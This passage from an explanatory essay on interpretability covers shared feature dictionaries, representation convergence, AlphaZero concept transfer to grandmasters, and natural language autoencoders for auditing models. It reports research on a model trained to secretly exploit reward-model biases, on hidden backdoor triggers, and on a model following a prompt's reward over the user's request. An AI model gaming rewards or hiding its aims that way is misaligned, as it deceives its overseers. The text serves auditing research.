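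*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) comes closer to the case of a weak and a strong model. It uses linear maps with an added constant to carry dictionaries from smaller models to larger ones in the same family, such as from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The transferred directions can span only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. Pythia-70M has 512 numbers per activation and Pythia-160M has 768, so the old dictionary cannot describe a third of the larger model's dimensions. A concept located there would correctly appear as a remainder. SharedSAE's new decoder has no such limit, so it reconstructs activations better, but it loses this warning that the old dictionary lacks a concept.

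Comparing a shared dictionary with separate ones cannot reveal concepts that both kinds of dictionary miss, because those concepts do not affect the ratio between the two. Both kinds leave between a sixth and a fifth of the variance unexplained, and both would probably miss a new model's most advanced concepts if those were rare. By the rule of thumb from the Claude dictionaries, 32,768 latents cover only concepts that occur at least once in about 33,000 tokens, which leaves out most specialised ideas.

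Every model in the study has between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and Ognev and colleagues note that larger models and other languages remain untested. Qwen3.5-2B is newer than the original four models but roughly comparable to them. To test whether a shared dictionary misses concepts in a stronger model, researchers could freeze a dictionary built on small models and attach a far larger model to it. They could then train a separate dictionary on the larger model to see which of its latents the attached version had folded into old ones. Specialist text would make the test more demanding, since any four models that have learned English should have similar concepts for general web pages.

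### How many latents have a clear label

A reusable vocabulary is useful only if readers can understand its entries. Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 latents, had a language model describe each one from the text that activated it most, and scored the descriptions for clarity, from 0 to 1, on all four models. They counted a description as clear if it scored at least 0.9, and 10.6% of the description-model pairs met that threshold.

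The separate dictionaries did no better, with 4.1% to 10.2% of their labels passing. Sharing a dictionary therefore does not seem to reduce clarity, although a sample of 100 latents is too small to establish differences of a few percentage points. When the labelling model wrote a separate description from each model's examples, 21.7% passed, but this gave each latent four chances to pass.

These figures look far worse than the result for Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders, where the labels of roughly 83% of exclusive latents passed. But the tests differ, because a rough description of the topic was enough to pass the crosscoder test. Many SharedSAE labels are similarly rough. One latent is labelled "word-initial uppercase fragment" based on three models' examples and "class or gourmet" based on the fourth's.

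When latents can be described, their descriptions agree well across models. Ognev and colleagues picked 90 latents and labeled each one four times, using one model's examples each time without seeing the others. All four labels named the same concept for 88 of the latents. The researchers chose these latents partly for their high correlation between models, so the result can't be generalized to typical latents. Only 15 of the 90 were abstract topics or patterns of discourse, and the rest concerned words, phrases and syntax.

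They also searched for more abstract features, starting from 13 families of concepts that earlier interpretability work had reported. Most candidates failed the checks, often because a latent responded to the topic of a passage rather than the concept. Those that passed include a latent for positive evaluation that responds in English and French, one for hedging ("perhaps", "may") and one for conditional clauses. Because the search started from known concepts, it could not have found an unfamiliar one.

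### The same latent can have different effects

A latent's effect on the output is less consistent across models than the text that activates it. The clarity of a latent's description in one model has a correlation of 0.93 with its clarity in another. For faithfulness, which measures whether intervening on the latent changes the behaviour in its label, the correlation is 0.37.

Ognev and colleagues then scored each labelled latent on two further scales: its role in recognising patterns in the input and its influence on the output. Between pairs of models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 and the output scores at 0.48, so one model's output scores account for about a quarter of the variation in another's. Even if the output scores correlated perfectly, a latent that is influential in both models could still influence their outputs in different directions.

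A more direct check is to strengthen the same latent in each model and compare the 30 tokens whose scores rise most. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, where 1 is complete agreement, while mismatched latents had an overlap of zero. The true agreement is probably higher because the comparison counts only identical strings. For example, a latent about rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and equivalent Chinese words in Qwen3.

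Steering also gave mixed results. Strengthening a latent for geology or for text in capital letters changed the output as expected in all four models. Strengthening latents for month names, large quantities or the years in citations never did, however strongly the researchers increased them. An auditor who reused the label "deception" from one model in another would therefore have decent grounds for thinking that similar text activates the latent in both, but would still have to intervene in the new model to learn whether the latent contributes to deceptive answers.

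### Do capable models converge?

Carrying labels from one model to the next would be safer if capable models tended to represent the world in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they do. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, text and images are like the shadows, and models trained on either would come to represent the reality behind both. The paper gives three reasons to expect this: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to contain the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

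Huh and colleagues measured how similarly vision and language models represent the same items by counting shared neighbours. They used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the proportion of neighbours that the two sets share. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong alignment plus noise or weak alignment with much left to explain.

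Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that part of the trend came from the size of the models. Similarity measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities among items give a positive score even to unrelated representations, and the score grows as the activations have more dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers, so a deeper model has more chances to get a high score by luck.

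Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each image is paired with the wrong one, and to compute the score again many times, including the search over layers. If $\tau$ is a value that the shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.40 with $\tau = 0.30$, for instance, becomes 0.14. After this correction, one standard measure of overall similarity no longer rose steadily with the language model's ability, and their correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between shared neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. The models' representations increasingly matched in which items are close to each other, but not in how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues called this claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and presented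 it as a refinement. It is a weaker claim because a match in the overall pattern would imply a match in neighbours, but not the reverse.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned how close those neighbours were. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest are the nearest 1%, and they may be only loosely related because the collection contains nothing closer. With 15 million items, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car might show cars in the same pose, while the ten nearest to its caption might describe the same model of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the score between images and text fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models or pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. The score between images and text held up when they compared the nearest 1% at every size, rather than the nearest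 ten, so the shared structure seems to consist of broad categories.

They also tested 55 language models, including newer and stronger ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' alignment with vision levelled off instead of continuing the trend that Huh and colleagues had found. On tests closer to predicting text, the trend partly continued.

Later papers mostly agree that whether models seem to converge depends on how strict the comparison is. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares relations between items using exact distances, and finds that this stricter test weakens the trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange the competing criteria in a single mathematical order, with the Platonic claim near the top and the shared-neighbour evidence near the bottom. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation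 Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) defends the original idea by proving that if two kinds of data depict one world, and training pairs up the same states of that world, the solutions are the same up to a rotation. A stronger model that learns from different data or for a different purpose may not meet those conditions.

For a vocabulary shared by language models, the relevant comparison is between language models, not between images and text. Koepke and colleagues also compared six language models on detailed descriptions of photographs from the same category. The models ranked the similarities between descriptions almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This helps explain why SharedSAE works, although descriptions of everyday photographs test only familiar concepts.

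Some of the agreement between language models also comes from their shared design. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models scored higher on one similarity measure (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The agreement was mostly in how the models process their input, and it was strongest on problems where their reasoning failed. Similarly, the models in SharedSAE agree well on which text activates a latent but less on the latent's effects.

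Even if the Platonic hypothesis were entirely correct, it would not justify using a weak model's dictionary on a strong model. Huh and colleagues found that the representations of the most capable vision models resembled one another, while those of weaker models varied. Convergence among strong models is a reason to expect one strong model's dictionary to suit another, but it implies that weak models' representations have not yet converged.

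### Two models can share a concept that people lack

Convergence between models also differs from convergence with people. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a claim about human concepts, but the Platonic hypothesis concerns only what models have in common. If the data contains a useful regularity that no person has noticed, two strong models might both find it for the same reasons they both find "dog". Their agreement would be evidence that the concept is real, even though it has no name. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often design AI systems to resemble people, so models could converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. This influence may weaken where developers train models to exceed human ability.

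SharedSAE shows that models can share latents that are poorly described. Most of the sampled latents lacked a clear label, yet the median latent has similar strengths in all four models, and a latent that is hard to label in one tends to be hard to label in the others. Most of these unlabelled latents are probably word fragments and other uninteresting patterns. But those that several models use in similar ways are better candidates for concepts missing from existing vocabularies than the 4,051 crosscoder latents with failed labels, because a quirk of a single model is less likely to appear in four. Finding them in several independently trained shared dictionaries would strengthen the case, since one joint training run can produce artefacts in all its models.

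## Chess concepts from AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

Language models learn from human text, so many of their latents unsurprisingly match human concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better place to look for concepts that people lack, because it learned chess only by playing against itself and beats the best human players. Researchers have searched its network for concepts that chess players already have and for ones they lack, and have tried to teach some of the new ones to four grandmasters.

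AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. Its search procedure uses the network to explore many continuations and picks the move that leads to the best one.

### Human concepts in a self-taught program

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, measured how much ordinary chess knowledge the network contains. They wrote 116 concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, as small computer functions, and took others from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. For each concept, they used up to 100,000 positions from human games to train a linear probe, a formula that predicts the concept's value from the activations at one layer. They repeated this for every layer and for checkpoints throughout AlphaZero's training.

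The probes recovered many of the concepts, at least partly. Their accuracy was usually low until about training step 32,000 of a million and then rose quickly. When McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's estimate of the game's result from piece counts alone, the weight on each piece settled near the value taught to beginners.

Other results suggest that the human concepts captured only part of what AlphaZero computes. The probe for Stockfish's threat score became more accurate during training, then less accurate as AlphaZero grew stronger. After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's score for material (the total worth of a side's pieces) also became harder to predict from the later layers. AlphaZero may have replaced these formulas with something better. Most probes reached their full accuracy by the tenth of the network's 20 layers, so the second half must either select moves or compute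 features missing from the list of human concepts. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring patterns without using the list, and could not explain most of those in the later layers.

### From better and worse lines of play to a vector

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts missing from existing lists. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that a direction in the activations can represent it. Because they had no examples of these concepts, they used AlphaZero's choices between good and bad plans to find them.

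The researchers began with two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, which differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of chess strength. With that gap, the stronger version scores about 61% against the weaker one. They then searched AlphaZero's games for positions where the two versions' networks favoured different moves, since such positions are likely to depend on something AlphaZero learned late.

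In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line (a sequence of moves and replies) and many worse lines that it rejected. Schut and colleagues look for a vector $v$ that scores higher along the preferred line than along the worse ones:

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ \ge\ v \cdot z_{t,j}^- + 1 \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and } j.$$

Here $z_t^+$ is the activation $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $z_{t,j}^-$ is the activation at the same depth in a worse line that branches off after $j$ moves. The norm $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, and making it small pushes most of them to zero. The published equation has no "+ 1", but some margin is needed because the all-zero vector would otherwise satisfy every condition. The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also globally best.

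Suppose activations have three numbers, and subtracting the worse line's activations from the preferred line's gives $(2, 1, 0)$ at one step and $(2, -1, 1)$ at the next. The smallest vector that satisfies both conditions is $(0.5, 0, 0)$. It uses only the first number because the other two do not separate the lines consistently.

When a plan is good because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers leave out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, since its choice between them may be arbitrary.

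A vector found this way could easily be meaningless. One of the layers Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 numbers per activation. A line ten moves deep, with worse lines branching off at five points, gives at most 50 conditions. With so many numbers to adjust, some vector will nearly always satisfy them all, and it may describe only a quirk of one position. The method therefore depends heavily on the two filters that follow.

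### The teachability filter

The first filter keeps a vector only if another network can learn something useful from it. The researchers search for other positions, which they call *prototypes*, where the vector scores higher throughout AlphaZero's preferred line than throughout a worse one. The solution to each prototype is AlphaZero's move.

For each concept, Schut and colleagues use an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero as the student. They choose the latest checkpoint that agrees with the final network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so the student can play chess but misses most of these moves. They train it to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and test it on the rest. As a control, they train the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because any training from a stronger player might help.

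Students that learned from prototypes improved much more on new prototypes than control students did. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. But they also improved more than the control students on random positions, so some of the benefit may have come from the prototypes being instructive positions in general, rather than from the concept they share.

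This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

### The novelty filter

The other filter is meant to remove concepts people already have. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and counted the independent directions in each set of activations. They looked for new concepts in two layers. In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and those from the human games spanned 7,857. In the layer that produces the move probabilities, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544.

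They then found the $k$ main directions of each set, $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's games and $u_i^h$ for the human ones, and measured how well each set could rebuild a concept vector $v$:

$$\text{novelty}_k(v) = \min_\beta \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^k \beta_i u_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_\gamma \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^k \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\rVert^2.$$

A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild the vector more accurately. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every $k$ tested. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Of 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

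This is a weak test of what people know. The concept vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games have an advantage in reconstructing them. AlphaZero also trained on its own games, and its network might separate those positions more finely than human ones even if both contained the same ideas. Grandmasters can also understand an idea that rarely comes up in their games. A good control would score the vectors against two random halves of AlphaZero's games to see how many pass by chance. Schut and colleagues knew that novelty is hard to judge, and chose a numerical measure partly because describing a new concept in words makes it sound like an old one.

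### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

One puzzle from this process illustrates the kind of concept that survived it. White has to choose a square for a bishop. The grandmaster put it on a sensible central square, where it helps control the middle of the board. AlphaZero put it further forward, where Black can attack it with a pawn. In the line AlphaZero calculated, Black does so, and the bishop retreats to the grandmaster's square. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that one black pawn has advanced one square.

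That pawn stands next to where Black's king will take shelter, and its advance leaves the king more exposed. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. Players normally avoid such trades. White then continues to bring out pieces and has the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose.

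In another puzzle for the same concept, White quietly improves the position of several pieces and then pushes a pawn away from its own king, which players learn to avoid. The grandmaster called the preparatory queen move useful and the pawn push "not natural". The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before being taught it, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive ends, often by improving the placement of one's pieces, but they warn that this description may be incomplete. They also say it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They used a graph to link the vector to the named chess concepts "space" and "recapture". These links help a reader relate the concept to familiar ones, but they still describe it in the old vocabulary, which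 carries the same risk as interpreting a new direction as "negotiation".

The queen sacrifice may not reflect a difference in concepts. AlphaZero may have found it by calculating six moves ahead, and the grandmaster may have missed it by not calculating far enough. The teachability filter is some evidence against this explanation, because the student networks chose their moves without search, but it doesn't settle what the human players were missing.

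### Four players, thirteen concepts

The four grandmasters each held or had held a world championship title. In phase 1, each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines but no verbal explanation of the ideas. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

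| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The paper gives the fourth player's change as +6, which would be correct for a score of 7 of 16.

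The study had no control group of players. For the network students, the researchers could compare prototypes with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster received random positions. This makes it harder to rule out an explanation that Schut and colleagues raise themselves, that after seeing a dozen strange solutions, a player may look for stranger moves whatever the concept. They think players at this level are less open to such priming because they search for unobvious ideas all the time. That is plausible, but a control group would have provided stronger evidence. The players also never learned which puzzles belonged together, so a general habit of looking for odd moves would have been easier to pick up than the concepts.

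The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if scores change by whole puzzles, and eight go up, three stay level and two go down, the standard error can't be much below 0.3, so the average gain is less than three standard errors from zero. A cruder check counts only whether scores rose or fell. If teaching did nothing and each of the ten changed scores was equally likely to go up or down, at least eight would go up about 5% of the time.

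Results for single concepts are very weak evidence. A player who solves a quarter of such puzzles without teaching will get two or more out of four about 26% of the time, so the rise from none to two on the queen-sacrifice concept could easily be luck. Each concept was taught to only one grandmaster, so there is also no way to tell whether a poor result means the concept is hard to learn or the player had a bad day.

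The puzzles are graded against AlphaZero's preferred moves, which can depend on the training run. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at a position in a common opening where many experts consider two replies equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave the other reply more than 85%. A grandmaster who disagrees with AlphaZero is therefore not always wrong, although such cases should be rarer in the puzzles, which leave out pairs of lines with similar ratings.

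A sample of four grandmasters can support the claim that some very strong players probably learned something from positions chosen using AlphaZero's activations. It is too small to show how large the effect is or how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. If the result holds up, these are good examples of concepts we lack words for, because people learned to use them from examples and nobody has named them.

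### Learning from AI in Go

Go players have also learned from AI without anyone extracting concepts for them. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both him and the commentators. Schut and colleagues use this move as their main example of knowledge that only a machine had. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about inventive AI systems, AlphaGo developer Lanctot points to 2023 research by Shin and colleagues, which found that human players improved in the years after AlphaGo while moving away from traditional strategies. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) continues this line of research.

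This kind of evidence covers far more than four people, but it does not identify the concepts they learned, and a player can copy a program's moves without understanding the reasons for them. *AI Finds A Way* adds that models can now explain their moves in English, which may speed up learning. An English explanation works well for a familiar idea that a player overlooked, but a player would probably still need examples to learn an idea that has no English name.

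### Applying the method to language models

The teachability filter would transfer most easily to language models, whose own checkpoints could serve as the weaker students. It could also help with the 4,051 crosscoder latents whose labels failed. If a latent represents a coherent concept, training an early checkpoint on texts that activate it should improve the checkpoint's performance on new texts of the same kind. If the latent mixes unrelated features, this training should help no more than training on random texts.

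Finding the vectors is harder in language models, because AlphaZero's search compares lines by their chances of winning, and most text has no such score. Code that must pass tests and proofs that a program can check come closest. For advice or persuasion, the comparison would have to rely on ratings from people or another model, and raters can't reward a distinction they don't notice. The resulting vector would represent what looks good to the raters, which is the problem with the human simulator in the vault.

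The novelty filter also has no obvious counterpart for language models. AlphaZero never saw human chess games, so they are a separate record of human play, whereas a language model learns from human writing. Researchers could compare activations on human texts with activations on the model's own texts, but these also differ in style, and the filter would probably pick up those differences first.

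The teachability filter also removes the concepts most relevant to whether anything is beyond human grasp, because it discards whatever an earlier AlphaZero cannot learn from a small set of examples. The search for vectors misses any concept that no straight direction represents. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023 preprint) concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". At most, this holds for the fewer than 2% of candidates that passed both filters. Many of the others were surely noise or old concepts, but the rest might include ideas that nobody could teach to a grandmaster.

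When the goal is teaching, it makes sense to drop candidate concepts that a weaker version of the model can't learn from examples, since a grandmaster's time is limited. An auditor would need to keep them. If the direction for one of these concepts strongly affects the model's behaviour, it may be part of what makes the model stronger, and the auditor should investigate it by steering even if nobody can explain it.

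## How much of a model's activity can be put into words

The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) need labels, but two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 turn activations directly into words. The first trains a language model to write a short description of an activation, and the second lists the words that the activation makes the model being studied more likely to output. Neither needs a dictionary of latents, so neither misses a concept because the dictionary has no latent for it. But both can describe what a model has learned only in existing words, so a concept without a word is harder to capture with them than with an SAE, which could at least have a latent for it.

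### An autoencoder with English in the middle

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built an autoencoder whose internal code is ordinary text. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models, and both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* gets an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it, in under 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* reads those paragraphs, without the activation, and tries to rebuild it. Training makes this loss small:

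$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\, \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is a text that the verbalizer $V$ writes about it, and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction.

Ordinary regression is enough to train the reconstructor, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because a text is a series of discrete word choices and the error's gradient can't pass back through them. The reward for each text is its negative squared error, so if one text leads to an error of 0.2 and another to 0.5, training makes the verbalizer favor the first.

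Plain copies of the model fail at this because the verbalizer has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore give both models a warm start. They cut passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to guess which features a language model would be using at the cut to predict what comes next. Claude is given only the passage, not the activation. The verbalizer then learns to produce Claude's guess from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The warm start alone typically gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4. In some early runs without it, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising.

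Reinforcement learning raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. Claude Opus 4.6 ended at the bottom of that range, with 0.61, and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 were above it throughout. Among open models, Gemma-3-27B went from 0.38 to 0.71 and Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.75. The training budgets differed, so these figures don't show that a stronger model is harder to put into words, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against comparing the Claude models by FVE. Despite its lower FVE, the Opus NLA did best on four of their five tests of whether the text recovers facts that the activation should contain.

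More training would probably recover some of the remaining 20% to 40% of the variance, since the FVE grew steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps. Some may be detail that doesn't fit into the text. Some may be "unverbalizable" information, which the model encodes in a form that it cannot express in language. The researchers give the example of a model with a hidden backdoor, a trigger that switches on unusual behaviour. The model may be unable to state its trigger even though other techniques can detect it. A concept that can't be described in one word or several would also fall in this remainder. The FVE doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Running the model on the reconstructions, as Gao and colleagues did with GPT-4, would at least show how much the missing part matters to the model's output.

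### Carthage and the false explanations

The warm start is worrying because it teaches the verbalizer to repeat guesses. A small outside team tested how much the guesses matter by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with altered starting explanations. They used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic did, and their NLA with unaltered explanations reached an FVE of 0.70.

In the simplest test, every one of Claude's explanations ended with an added sentence declaring that Carthage must be destroyed, a saying associated with the Roman senator Cato the Elder. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations the same way. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 of its 780 steps. The sentence was identical for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information, and it took up space in a text limited to 150 tokens.

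They then had Claude write a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list of retailers to Carthage's merchant networks. This was slightly harder to remove. After 100 steps, 9% of the explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did.

The Carthage tests are reassuring about contamination unrelated to the activation. The team's last test planted errors that did depend on the activation. The team asked Claude to identify the relevant features of each passage, then write related but false statements. For instance, the explanation for a passage about a Latin American textile workshop traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages. Another Claude model later split the NLAs' explanations into separate claims and scored each for accuracy against the original passage.

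| Starting explanations | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Accurate claims after warm start | Accurate claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Claude's false statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started with false statements reconstructed the activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA, though hardly anything it wrote was true. The ordinary NLA's text also became less accurate as its FVE rose.

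Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 produces considerably more accurate text. About 64% of its claims about a passage's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Its false claims are usually near misses, such as naming a king of the right dynasty whom the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly level during training in Anthropic's runs. The 7.6% figure therefore probably doesn't apply to large models, but even for them a good FVE is no evidence that the text is true.

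This is partly because most of the FVE comes from a small part of the text. Each explanation ends with a paragraph about the last token, and Claude nearly always quoted that token correctly even when it was inventing everything else. An NLA trained on the final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The rest of a normal explanation, including the topic and any sign that the model suspects a test, therefore added only about 0.03, though it is the part auditors mostly want to read.

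### Text that carries information without meaning it

The other part of the explanation is that the loss cannot tell a true description from a consistent false one. Let $\pi$ be any one-to-one rewriting of texts, such as swapping the words "banking" and "sailing" wherever they occur. Suppose the verbalizer applies $\pi$ to everything it writes, and the reconstructor undoes the swap before reading. The reconstruction is then

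$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\big) = R(z),$$

so the loss is exactly what it was before. A person reading the text would learn that the model is processing something about sailing when it is processing something about banking. Only the starting point stands in the way. The reconstructor begins as a model that reads English, the warm start ties texts to topics, and a penalty during training limits how far the verbalizer drifts.

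Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes, in which a verbalizer might, for instance, write "big" when some number in the activation is positive and "large" when it is negative. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their order or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only a little, and the gap did not widen during training. This is good evidence against codes that depend on the exact wording. It is much weaker evidence against swapped content, because translating a false claim about sailing into French preserves the claim.

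Editing the text is a better test of whether the text means what it seems to. Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot with "rabbit", and the NLA's text at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed rabbits to mice and carrots to cheese in the text, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. With enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time.

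That edit put the word "mouse" into the text, so it might simply have promoted the word. In another test the prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steering with the difference produced many more odd answers than a random vector did. The edit mentioned nothing about odd numbers, so the reconstructor must have read "penalty" in roughly its English sense. (The model's taste for even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.)

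Nobody can check the NLA's text by reading the activations, the way a bilingual reader can check a translation against the original, so the text is best treated as a set of informed hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat it this way, trusting themes more than details, giving more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens, and confirming the interesting ones by other means. Deleting true claims from the text damages the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a single claim is true.

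After the warm start, the verbalizer also resembles the reporter in the vault. It begins by imitating what an outside reader would conclude, because Claude's guesses depend on the passage, which any outsider can read. Reconstruction then adds a requirement that the vault's reporter didn't have, since a text that leaves out something large in the activation will rebuild it badly. But the text only has to include the information in some form, and the false-statement test shows how loose that form can be.

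If people have no word for a concept, the verbalizer would probably describe it with a familiar phrase. In the negotiation example, it might write "negotiation between parties who know each other" whenever the activation lies along the new direction $c$, and the reconstructor would learn to turn that phrase into $c$. The text would read naturally, and there would be no large remainder to signal a missing concept, as there is with an old dictionary.

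But an NLA can be better than a dictionary at finding concepts the dictionary lacks. The researchers tested this on a version of Haiku 3.5 that had read fabricated documents about biases in *reward models*, the models that grade answers during training, and had learned to exploit those biases secretly. They trained both an SAE and an NLA on general text without those documents. In an automated investigation, the SAE's evidence covered individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connects them. The NLA's text did refer to known reward-model biases, and sometimes to the fictional study that described them. In principle, a verbalizer can also read facts that no single direction represents, such as whether two nodes of the vault's predictor are equal.

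The NLA had two advantages, though. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the model that had read the documents, and the documents described the concept in English. The result also depended on the layer. NLAs that read a later layer never mentioned reward models.

### The words an activation makes more likely

The second method begins at the other end, with the unembedding matrix $W_U$ that scores the possible next tokens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues extend this to the middle layers with a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. It relies on the average effect that a small change at a middle layer has on the last one:

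$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{scores}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell).$$

The derivative is a table of slopes, each giving how much one number in the final activation at token $t'$ changes when one number in the layer-$\ell$ activation at token $t$ changes slightly. The average runs over all positions $t$, all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text. The lens multiplies a middle-layer activation by the averaged table, applies the model's usual rescaling ("norm") and reads off a score for each token.

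An activation can make a word more likely for reasons specific to one passage. Averaging across many passages keeps the words that the activation tends to promote, even if the model never outputs them in this one. In effect, every token gets its own direction at each layer. Unlike an NLA, the lens has no second language model that could add made-up details.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens ranks it highly at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer became 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

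### J-space and the rest of the activation

There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so the token directions could rebuild nearly any activation if there were no limit on how many could be used. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define *J-space* as everything that can be built by adding a small number of token directions with positive weights. They usually allow up to 25 directions, because about that many are active above chance at a typical token.

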